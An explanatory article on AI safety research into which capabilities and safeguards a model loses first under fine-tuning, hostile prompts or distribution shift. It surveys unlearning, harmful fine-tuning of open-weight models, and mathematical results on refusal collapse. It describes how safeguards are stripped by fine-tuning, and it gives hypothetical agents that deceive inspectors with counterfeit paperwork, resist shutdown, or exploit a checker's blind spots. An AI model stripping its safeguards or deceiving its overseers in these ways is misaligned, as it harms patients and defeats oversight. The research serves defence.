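# Designing which capabilities AI systems lose first under pressure

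## What it means for one capability to fail before another

An AI model under pressure can lose some abilities before others. Retraining, hostile prompts or unfamiliar questions can lower a language model's performance in one subject while barely affecting another, and can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests without reducing its knowledge. A model's failure order is the sequence in which its capabilities and safeguards drop below a set level as one kind of pressure rises. Some AI safety researchers are trying to find out whether a developer can choose that order in advance, so that dangerous abilities fail first, or so that restoring them damages the rest of the model.

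Suppose a model is good at both medicine and pathogen engineering, which means altering viruses or bacteria to make them more contagious or deadly. Its developer trains it to refuse requests about pathogens and then publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A stranger downloads the weights and trains the model further on new examples. Which skill should be harder for the stranger to keep or recover?

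If a model must lose either pathogen engineering or medical knowledge first, pathogen engineering is the obvious choice. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal as their example of something a model should not provide in any context, whereas medical knowledge has many good uses. Making the capabilities fail in that order is much harder than choosing the order, partly because both draw on much of the same biology.

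The stranger is realistic. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that an open-weight release cannot be undone. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Before releasing that model, OpenAI tested what a stranger could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company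 rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

### How training gives a model its skills

A neural network consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. The weights start at arbitrary values. During training, the network makes predictions about batches of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. A language model usually predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

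The loss is the number that training tries to bring down. For a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that word; at one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Averaging over many words gives the loss L for a whole body of text. The gradient, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Training then takes a small step against the gradient:

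new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model using the same kind of step on far fewer examples. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. The stranger in the example starts with a pretrained model and therefore pays only for fine-tuning.

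*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) defines two losses for harmful fine-tuning. Harmful loss is the model's average prediction loss on dangerous requests paired with answers that fulfil them, and capability loss is its average prediction loss on tasks that measure general ability. An attacker uses gradient descent to lower the harmful loss. Because both losses depend on the same weights, each step may also raise or lower the capability loss. Much of the work on failure order is an attempt to control that side effect before the weights leave the developer's control.

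### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, as measured by its score on tasks with checkable answers. A safeguard is a trained tendency or an added mechanism that stops the model from using a capability it still has. Refusal is the most familiar safeguard. A model that refuses to explain how to enhance a virus may still have every relevant fact in its weights. Refusal would be unnecessary if the model had lost those facts.

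Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. They say that training on demonstrations of good behaviour or on human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities, while filtering the training data and unlearning (training that tries to take chosen knowledge out of a finished model) could remove them. But unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge later re-emerges. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, draws a similar distinction based on what a method is intended to do. It adds that removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful.

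In practice, then, "lost" is a matter of degree, best measured by how much work it takes to recover the capability. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that work using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with the medical text filtered out, and another in which they also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Both models could still learn medicine, but to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as the filtered one.

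### How researchers test for hazardous and general knowledge

Most experiments on this subject report two scores. The score for hazardous knowledge usually comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which guessing earns 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, gives a total of 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses the test, gives approximate counts of 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, or about 3,670 in total.

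Publishing real weapons questions would be dangerous, so the published questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. To check that this proxy works, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the test tracks hazardous knowledge. Scores are weaker evidence of what someone could do with the model. A low score suggests that the model lacks the facts for misuse, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine those facts into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

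The general half is commonly MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test is old by the field's standards but still used. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models to it.

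Li and colleagues, for example, applied their unlearning procedure to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, and its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

An average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them, as it did here. The model retained college biology but lost much of its virology, which both medicine and pathogen engineering rely on. A model can also score low on WMDP either because it lacks the answers or because it withholds them. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to read the answers out of the model's internal activity. These did only slightly better than chance, which is evidence against withholding but doesn't show whether retraining could bring the knowledge back.

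### Who applies the pressure

Much of the pressure on a model comes from people who mean no harm. Ordinary users supply inputs that differ from the training data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. A doctor may describe a rare disease, or a programmer may paste in code that uses a library newer than the model. Businesses apply pressure when they give long tasks to models running as agents, which plan and act over many steps. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Developers and hobbyists apply pressure when they compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, by storing its weights with less precision or discarding some of them.

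Hostile prompts come from users who want something the model would otherwise refuse. These users only need a way to send it text, not access to its weights.

Further training requires more access, either to the weights or to a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. It can also be done without harmful intent. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the observation that fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems can break its safety guardrails, even though the problems are harmless. A company that adapts a model for tutoring may therefore make it refuse less without ever noticing. Zloczower and colleagues stress that a deliberate attacker has a further advantage, because the developer commits to a defence before release and the attacker then decides how long to train against it.

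The order in which capabilities fail under one kind of pressure is weak evidence of the order under another. Compression disturbs weights across the whole model regardless of subject, whereas harmful fine-tuning pushes them in a direction the attacker chose for its effect. A claim that dangerous knowledge "goes first" is therefore incomplete unless the pressure is specified. Measuring failure order precisely also requires deciding in advance the level at which a capability counts as lost.

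### Three design goals

Researchers pursue three aims that are easily confused. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge and 70% on a test of general knowledge, when random guessing would score 25% on each, and refuses 95% of dangerous requests. The table gives invented scores for this model after heavy pressure, with one design for each aim, assuming the design achieves it.

| Design goal | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Refusals per 100 dangerous requests |
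|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities drop before benign ones | 30% | 66% | Any number |
| Dangerous capability returns only at the price of general capability | 68% | 35% | 5 |
| The safeguard outlasts the capability it guards | 28% | 30% | 90 |

A model that loses dangerous capabilities before benign ones becomes a poor guide to pathogens while it is still a competent medical assistant. Aiming for this order makes sense for accidental pressure as well as for attacks. It also fits a wider preference for benign failures, in which a system stops being useful, over malign ones, in which it stays competent at something harmful.

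Some defences let the stranger regain the pathogen skill but make the retraining damage everything else the model can do, including medicine. The doctor, who never attempts harmful fine-tuning, keeps a working model. Zloczower and colleagues call these self-destruction defences. The reasoning is that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence only has to prevent one of the two.

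Evaluators need to check whether the damage is unavoidable, because clumsy retraining harms ordinary models too. In *TamperBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for safeguards, the model Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a related test of general knowledge, when the testers selected the harmful fine-tuning run that produced the most harmful answers, regardless of how much general capability the model lost. An attacker who wants a useful model will choose gentler settings, so a self-destruction defence has to hold against that attacker as well.

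For the safeguard to outlast the capability, the model must keep refusing hazardous requests for as long as it could still help with them, regardless of which knowledge it loses first. The final scores in the table are not enough to establish this, because the refusals must also hold at every earlier stage, while the hazardous score was still high. A model can fully meet this requirement and keep all its knowledge of pathogens, which leaves the developer dependent on refusals alone.

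The published categories do not fully match these goals. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences into self-destruction and "anchoring", which covers anything meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Some anchoring methods are designed to preserve refusals and others to remove information. An anchored model that reportedly stayed harmless under attack may therefore have lost the ability to help, or kept it and still refused, and only a capability test can distinguish the two cases.

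None of the three goals is a guarantee for open-weight models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) states that no known method definitively prevents others from training such models. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

### Fail-safe, fail-open and fail-closed

Engineers have older terms for planned failure. A fail-safe device does little or no harm when it breaks, like a lorry's air brakes, which clamp on if the air pressure drops. An electric lock fails open if a power cut releases it and fails closed if a power cut leaves it locked. Which is safer depends on whether the main risk is fire or theft, and Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, warns that "fail-safe" has carried both meanings. He also defines "fail-soft", the selective shutdown of affected, non-essential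 functions. Losing dangerous capabilities first is similar, except that functions are chosen for shutdown by how dangerous they are.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, find that refusal in current models fails open. In the four models they examined, suppressing a single internal feature sharply raised the rate of harmful answers, even though refusal involves several such features. Physical installations often avoid this weakness by keeping protection separate from ordinary control. The ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, has a dedicated and redundant safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of routine control (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). A language model's trained refusals lack this separation because they are stored in the same weights as its skills.

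## Arguments for wanting some failures before others

Arguments about how AI systems should fail begin with a comparison of which failures would be worse. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly, often erratically. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but serves a goal that nobody intended.

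Benign failures, which Christiano compared to security vulnerabilities, can do serious damage, but the damage has no consistent direction. Malign failures consistently favour whatever the system happens to be pursuing, at people's expense. Christiano thought malign failures could threaten humanity's survival even without a war, a weapon or some other danger to make them worse.

Christiano also thought malign failures might be the only kind that developers could rule out in the worst case, meaning on every possible input. Some input will always confuse a system, so nobody can promise good performance everywhere. Avoiding malign failure is a weaker requirement, because the system may get things wrong as long as it never produces an output that a good overseer would recognise as catastrophic. He wanted the overseer to be significantly smarter than the model. To find or rule out catastrophic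 outputs, he proposed training the model against an adversary that searches for them, proving mathematically that none exist, or inspecting the model's internal workings. He expected all of this to be very difficult.

Christiano's category of benign failures includes even those that help an outside attacker. If a hostile prompt confuses a model into explaining how to make a virus deadlier, the model has failed benignly in his sense. His argument is therefore a reason to want a system to lose its competence when it loses its intended goal. Justifying a design that loses its ability to engineer pathogens before its medical ability requires a separate argument about misuse.

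### Capability and alignment as two axes

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) divides it into two axes, though engineers usually treat it as one quantity. The first axis is how much of its capability a system keeps. The second is how much of its alignment it keeps, meaning how far it still aims at what its developers wanted.

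A hypothetical AI agent buys medicines for a hospital, and its developers want those medicines to be safe. Every supplier it could choose during training was licensed, so an agent that aimed only for low prices would have scored as well as one that aimed for safety. Then, in a shortage, the licensed suppliers run out of stock.

| What the agent aims for | It stays competent | It becomes confused |
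|---|---|---|
| Safe drugs | Finds a licensed substitute and arranges delivery | Looks for a substitute but orders the wrong dose, which the pharmacist sends back |
| The lowest price | Buys counterfeits and words the paperwork so that they pass inspection | Tries to buy counterfeits but sends an order that no seller can read |

The hospital benefits from the agent's competence if the agent's goal is safe drugs, but is better off with the unreadable order if the goal is the lowest price. Mikulik argues more generally that robust capability is good only to the extent that alignment is equally robust, and that for some systems total confusion may be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A capable agent with the wrong objective might, for instance, hinder people's attempts to shut it down. The two kinds of agent looked identical in training, so a designer can't rely on training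 behavior to tell them apart. The hospital therefore needs an agent that loses its competence as soon as it loses the right goal.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the case in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced it in game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known example comes close to the severity that a catastrophe would require, that many examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why an agent in a game should not collect keys and ignore the chests they open. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because explaining the right goal is a capability, and Mikulik's concern is that capability can survive when the goal does not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026)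 give the sceptics better support in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned and acted, a pattern closer to industrial accidents than to steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Parts that weaken at different rates

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, asked what happens to a safety scheme when the abilities it relies on turn out stronger or weaker than planned. A scheme is robust to scaling up if it still works when the AI becomes very powerful. Robustness to scaling down concerns an AI that is less capable than the scheme assumed. The scheme usually cannot keep working in that case, but it may be able to fail gracefully. A scheme is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on two parts of the system being equally strong.

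The relative scale of an AI system's parts is one reason to care which fails first. Garrabrant gives the example of an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws. If the suggester becomes more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. The same can happen if the two start out equal and pressure weakens the checker first. A safeguard therefore has to withstand pressure longer than the capability it checks, however strong the safeguard was at release.

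Christiano gave an example where this kind of imbalance undermines his own distinction. Suppose an AI predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Because the search is powerful, it finds exactly the strategies that the predictor overrates, even though the predictor's errors are slight and seem like ordinary incompetence.

Weak prediction is more likely to cause a malign failure when the search stays strong. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and one in every 100,000 is a harmful plan that the predictor gives a top rating. An AI that considers 20 plans at random has about a 0.02% chance of finding one of these harmful plans. An AI that considers all million will find about ten, and if the predictor rates them above every good plan, the AI will choose one, even though the predictor is no less accurate than in the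 first case.

Christiano hoped to distinguish benign from malign failures more clearly by building corrigible systems, which let people correct them, instead of systems that pursue the best possible outcome. He called this hope highly speculative. The example at least suggests limiting the search whenever the predictions become unreliable. It also means that "let the system become incompetent" is too vague an instruction, because the harm here comes from making only one part of the system incompetent.

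### Models that know only what their use requires

The argument about misuse concerns what a model knows, whatever its goals. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (2023) proposes that advanced AI systems in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended application requires. His proposal still allows for broad systems. For example, an image generator can be useful for many things without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

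Casper's main reason is that developers cannot anticipate every failure. A refusal works only if the model detects the request it is meant to refuse, but a model that lacks an ability cannot use it in response to any request, including one that nobody thought to test. Casper describes two ways to limit a model's abilities. In passive scoping, which works like a whitelist, the developer keeps the wanted abilities and lets the model forget, or never learn, everything else. Active scoping works like a blacklist and removes particular abilities. Only passive scoping protects against dangers the developer has failed to list, but it also removes many harmless abilities that somebody might have wanted.

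Casper thinks ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to either task because it mostly suppresses knowledge, and he cites experiments in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. He also concedes that careful selection of training data might not be enough, because models may learn to do harmful things from text that looks benign, and a model trained on very restricted data might not be capable enough for the uses people want.

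Siddiqui and colleagues turn this preference into a policy position, arguing that developers should treat capability control, which sets hard limits on what a system can do, as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since a request may be fine in a classroom and criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting dangerous requests as educational. Hard limits apply in every context. They would enforce these limits through the training data, changes to the model itself, and filters and monitors around the deployed system. Filters and monitors remove nothing from the model, so they are not arguing for removal alone.

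Proponents answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no further control. They reply that hard limits are a backstop for when alignment fails. The second is that knowledge inside a large model is too diffuse to remove without damaging general reasoning. They grant the difficulty but say that making a capability more expensive to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited money and data. This seems right for hobbyists, but it is much less reassuring when the attacker is a well-funded laboratory.

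They also acknowledge a drawback to their position. Alignment training often makes models somewhat worse at other tasks, and they conjecture that most of this loss comes from controlling capabilities rather than from teaching models to follow people's intentions. Their evidence is that models refuse harmless requests, which is suggestive but does not measure how much of the loss comes from each source.

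### When the useful and the dangerous skill are the same

Siddiqui and colleagues list the overlap between medicine and pathogen engineering among the open problems for their own proposal. Thomas Kwa, responding to Casper's post, noted that expertise such as programming does not reduce to a list of facts, although he still thought it possible to remove. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of the post, observed that culturing a pathogen takes the same laboratory skills whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. He saw two options for such skills: a model that understands the consequences of its work and is aligned enough to choose well, or a tool that only authorised people can use, with every use logged. Both leave the dangerous skill in place and control its use rather than the order in which capabilities fail.

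Another reader, Gabe M, was more hopeful. He suggested that the harmful material may be a small cluster within biology, which a developer might cut out while leaving the rest of the subject alone. A commenter called aog doubted that the danger lies in particular documents, because a model could piece together an attack from individually harmless textbooks. Siddiqui and colleagues share this worry and consider filters around the deployed system the best protection against it. Such filters don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

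Removing knowledge could also leave a model less able to protect itself. A commenter, MiguelDev, argued that a model with only harmless knowledge is like a rabbit among predators, unable to recognise manipulation. Dearnaley replied by suggesting that the bad examples stay in the training data but be labelled as bad, so that the model learns to recognise both kinds of behaviour and can be told which to produce. This suits deceit, because recognising it and performing it are related but different skills. The approach is a poor fit for weapons recipes, since the model still learns any recipe that is labelled as bad. Casper's list of things to remove separates facts, tendencies and skills, and the case for removal is strongest for facts that very few legitimate users need.

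### Whether goals and abilities come apart

Mikulik's two axes depend on an observer being able to tell a system's goals from its abilities. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes the extreme case, a "wrapper mind" whose abilities form a self-contained module that could serve any goal. Real networks may be nothing like this. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that alignment and capabilities will be intertwined inside language models. If so, weakening one could easily disturb the other.

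There is also a formal obstacle to inferring what an agent wants from its actions. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer who sees this policy cannot uniquely split it into a reward function, which records what the agent wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns those wants into actions.

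When the hospital's agent buys counterfeit drugs, it could be a good planner that wants low prices, a bad planner that wants safe drugs, or a perfectly perverse planner that wants to spend as much as possible and always does the reverse. All three descriptions predict the same purchases, and if each covers the agent's whole policy, watching it in more situations cannot tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description does not solve the problem, because some wrong descriptions are simple enough to pass that test and lead to very bad results for anyone who acts on them. An observer also needs assumptions about what the agent values or how it errs, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

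This result weakens an early proposal for measuring the axes. A commenter called William_S suggested inferring a system's goal from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, training a new system to pursue that goal equally well, and using the number of training steps as a measure of competence. This method depends on inferring the goal from behaviour, but according to the theorem, behaviour does not determine the goal.

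In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one participant asked why anyone should prefer two axes to one if behaviour can't be split into goals and capabilities. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out the split only without extra assumptions, and that people usually have extra information. Someone who programs a robot's goal by hand knows the goal is not at fault when the planner fails to find a route. With a trained model, researchers can change the prompt or fine-tune it slightly and see whether the missing performance returns.

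Recent experiments support this practical reply. *No More, No Less* (2026) gave AI agents working at a command line both useful cues and irrelevant distractors. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low score for keeping to the user's task, while Claude Opus 4.7's two scores were much closer together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested whether models that behave badly after fine-tuning have merely become less capable. Lost capability explained only a small part of the change in behaviour, and almost none of the change in flattery or discrimination. In both studies the researchers decided beforehand what counted as correct behaviour, which provides the kind of assumption the theorem requires. The studies show that two scores can move separately, but not that a network stores goals and abilities in separate places. A designer who wants to weaken one without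 the other needs evidence closer to the second claim.

### When incompetence is the disaster

The hospital's agent did little harm when it became confused, but only because a pharmacist checked the order. Without the pharmacist, a wrong dose could kill a patient even if the agent had good intentions. Christiano acknowledged that benign failures could threaten humanity's survival in high-stakes situations, just as human incompetence could.

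*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method of hazard analysis from engineering to AI. It includes the case of a supervisor who overestimates an AI and relies on it for a task beyond its abilities, so that the control system fails because the AI is too weak. Deliberately making an AI weaker under pressure creates the same hazard unless the supervisor knows the AI has become weaker, so a visible loss of ability is much safer than a silent one.

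One participant in the online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposed that a robot should shut down in a controlled way whenever its surroundings differ too much from its training. The robot would compress its sensor readings using a model of the training data, and stop if too much data remained after compression. For example, a factory robot would stop if it opened an emergency exit and saw the sky.

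Another participant replied that some unfamiliar things compress well, so a new machine on the factory floor might look ordinary to the robot and still cause behavior nobody intended. The proposer then suggested also comparing the robot's predictions with what happens and stopping it when errors accumulate, but was unsure how to do the mathematics reliably. Even with a perfect detector, stopping might not be safe. A stationary factory robot is usually harmless, but a purchasing agent that halts during a shortage leaves the wards without drugs unless a person takes over.

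Making all AI weak would prevent many malign failures, but few people would accept the loss of useful capabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that AI systems from 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but that building only such systems is not a workable proposal because stronger ones are so useful that many developers would keep making them. The case for choosing which capabilities fail first is strongest where incompetence can be limited to the dangerous abilities, or to moments when someone else can take over.

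### Skills have to come from training

Christiano gave another reason to think malign failures are avoidable. Doing something intelligent and harmful requires skill, and a model trained by gradient descent gets skill only from training. If part of a network never affects the model's output on any training example, changing the weights in that part doesn't change the loss. Their gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves them at their arbitrary starting values, and that part cannot do anything intelligent later. A malign failure in an unfamiliar situation must therefore reuse parts of the network that the model used in training. For example, an agent that can get counterfeit drugs past an inspector would have learned to write convincing paperwork by filing honest orders.

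If a model under pressure can use only mechanisms it exercised in training, inspectors can look for the ingredients of a malign failure in mechanisms that are already active on ordinary training data. Developers also have a reason to keep dangerous material out of that data, since a skill whose components the model never exercised should not appear under pressure. But unfamiliar surroundings alone will not disable a skill with everyday uses, because ordinary training exercises its components too.

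The online discussion about factory robots began with a stronger version of Christiano's idea, called the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". It says that a model trained towards the right goal will also stop acting intelligently in any situation unfamiliar enough to make it misaligned. If this were true, developers would get the safe failure order without having to design for it. The person who proposed the conjecture found it plausible but was unsure that it always held, and asked whether an AI agent fighting for one army might, in unfamiliar circumstances, defect to another and keep its fighting skills.

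The first person to reply rejected the conjecture, arguing that even if the machinery does the same thing in a new situation as it did in training, nothing guarantees that it still serves the same goal there, or that it ever served the intended one. Another participant added that a model's abilities and its alignment may both rely on simplifications that hold only near the training data, and that nothing guarantees the ones behind alignment hold as far from that data as the ones behind ability. These objections defeat the conjecture but not Christiano's claim, which concerns only where skill comes from.

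Methods for inspecting a model's internals are still at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, described its attempt in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). One aim is to estimate, without finding an input that triggers it, how likely a model is to produce a rare, catastrophic output. In tests on small language models, ARC's method did better than sampling inputs at random but no better than deliberately searching for inputs that trigger the output. A detailed critique argued that no result yet justified making ARC's mathematical notion of an explanation so central to its research. In its reply, ARC counted its approach among those that remain largely unproven.

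Arguments can rank outcomes and expose a plan's hidden assumptions, but they cannot say what a particular network learned. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and so behave differently elsewhere. They also describe how training might favour a simple, misaligned solution over an accurate, complex one. In a statistical model of learning from n examples, the balance between the two is approximately

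log odds of the simple solution ≈ (λ₂ − λ₁) × ln n − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) × n

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average losses of the simple and the accurate solution, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure their complexity. Take a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, both invented. With 1,000 examples the result is about +59, which strongly favours the simple solution. With 20,000 it is about −101, and the accurate solution wins. Applying this to gradient descent is a hypothesis, and λ depends on the data as well as the network, so researchers have to estimate it.

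The same limit applies to arguments about dangerous knowledge. An argument can establish that a hospital should prefer a model that loses pathogen engineering before medicine, but finding out whether a particular model does so, and how much retraining would restore the lost skill, requires an experiment on that model.

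## Mathematical results on how fast capabilities are lost and regained

Several research groups have used mathematics to predict how quickly further training erases one thing a model has learned and restores another. Their results suggest why refusals tend to disappear before knowledge does, and why a developer can slow down all retraining more easily than harmful retraining alone. None of the results determines the complete order in which a model loses its capabilities.

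### The elasticity theorem

A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. A word that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. The total number of bits for a text equals the training loss summed over that text, in a different unit, so a model with a low loss on a dataset also compresses it well.

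Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use this equivalence to study how a little new data affects earlier training. They analyse an idealised compressor instead of a neural network. The compressor arranges the texts in a dataset as a branching tree, learns the exact frequency of every branch down to some depth, which is greater for larger models, and gives the most common sequences the shortest codes.

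The compression rate γ is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a model that stores 1,000 bits of text in 400 has a rate of 0.4. Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate for comparing them:

normalized rate = log M − γ

where M is the number of different sequences the tree contains once the compressor has cut it off at its maximum depth.

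The theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is very large, like a pretraining corpus. D₂ is much smaller, like a set of safety examples, and D₃ is a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows from almost nothing,

rate of change for D₂ = Θ(k × rate of change for D₁)

where both changes are in the normalized compression rate, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If D₁ were ten times larger, the new data would disturb D₂ about ten times as much relative to D₁. The constant depends on the statistics of the text, so the theorem predicts how the disparity grows but not its actual size.

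The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent and that sequence frequencies in each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. It also assumes that the model learns all three together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Ji and colleagues describe a smaller normalized rate as better compression, but their formula gives a larger value when the compressed text is shorter, so the ratio between the two changes is more reliable than their signs.

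A simpler argument than the paper's proof shows how such a ratio could arise. Suppose a model has learned from a million pretraining documents and a thousand refusal examples, and training has minimized its total loss. A tiny change in the weights then leaves the total almost unchanged. If that change raises the average loss on the refusal examples by 0.1, their combined loss rises by 100, so the combined loss on the pretraining documents must fall by about 100. That is about 0.0001 per document, a thousandth of the average change on the refusal examples.

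Ji and colleagues compare the effect to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the weaker spring stretches further. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity", and they test two forms of it.

To test resistance, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on the outputs of the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

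To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse, so it isn't specific to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the pull to the training examples where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the target answers.

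Developers teach refusals with far less data than they use for pretraining, so further training should weaken refusals well before it weakens what the model knows. This order is undesirable because the model would stop refusing harmful requests while it still knew how to fulfill them.

Ji and colleagues measured the tone and safety of answers, not factual knowledge, so any consequence for dangerous knowledge is an inference. If a model learned about pathogens from its huge pretraining corpus and unlearned them from a small forget set, elasticity suggests that the unlearning would be lost before the knowledge. But a dangerous topic that appears in very few documents might itself behave like a small dataset and be easy to disturb. The theorem cannot settle this, because its proof requires independence, and a rare topic in biology is not independent of the rest of biology.

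### How harmless training reaches the refusals

Dataset size does not explain why training on mathematics problems should affect refusals at all. Refusals seem to depend heavily on a few directions, or particular combinations of weight changes. A model has billions of weights, so a random update would almost certainly change them very little in those directions.

Springer and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out avoiding the sensitive directions and still bend towards them. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the change in the weights after a short training time t is approximately

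−t × g + (t²/2) × (the rate at which g changes along g)

The initial gradient g from the mathematics problems may have almost no component in the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the t² term in their movement, where t is training time, can still move them in those directions. The damage to refusals grows with the square of this drift, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the minimum damage by 16, which would make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

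The result holds only if sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the starting gradient nearly avoids them, and the training path bends towards them. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in two small models. They also found that, in most cases, updates from risky datasets overlapped more with the sensitive directions than updates from harmless ones. This relationship was unclear with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. They did not measure the bending because it required too much computation, so their evidence supports the ideas behind the law better than the fourth power itself.

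### How curvature limits the speed of learning

Curvature can also help the developer, because it limits how quickly anyone can retrain a model. For example, the loss 50w², which depends on a single weight w, has gradient 100w. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes w straight to the minimum at zero, but with a learning rate of 0.03, each step turns w into −2w, doubling its distance from the minimum.

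The smoothness constant L (not the loss, which shares the letter) measures the sharpest curvature. It is the smallest number such that moving the weights by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than L × d. In the example, L is 100, and any learning rate above 2/L makes training diverge. In a model with many weights, the most sharply curved direction sets this limit, so training is slow along all the flatter ones.

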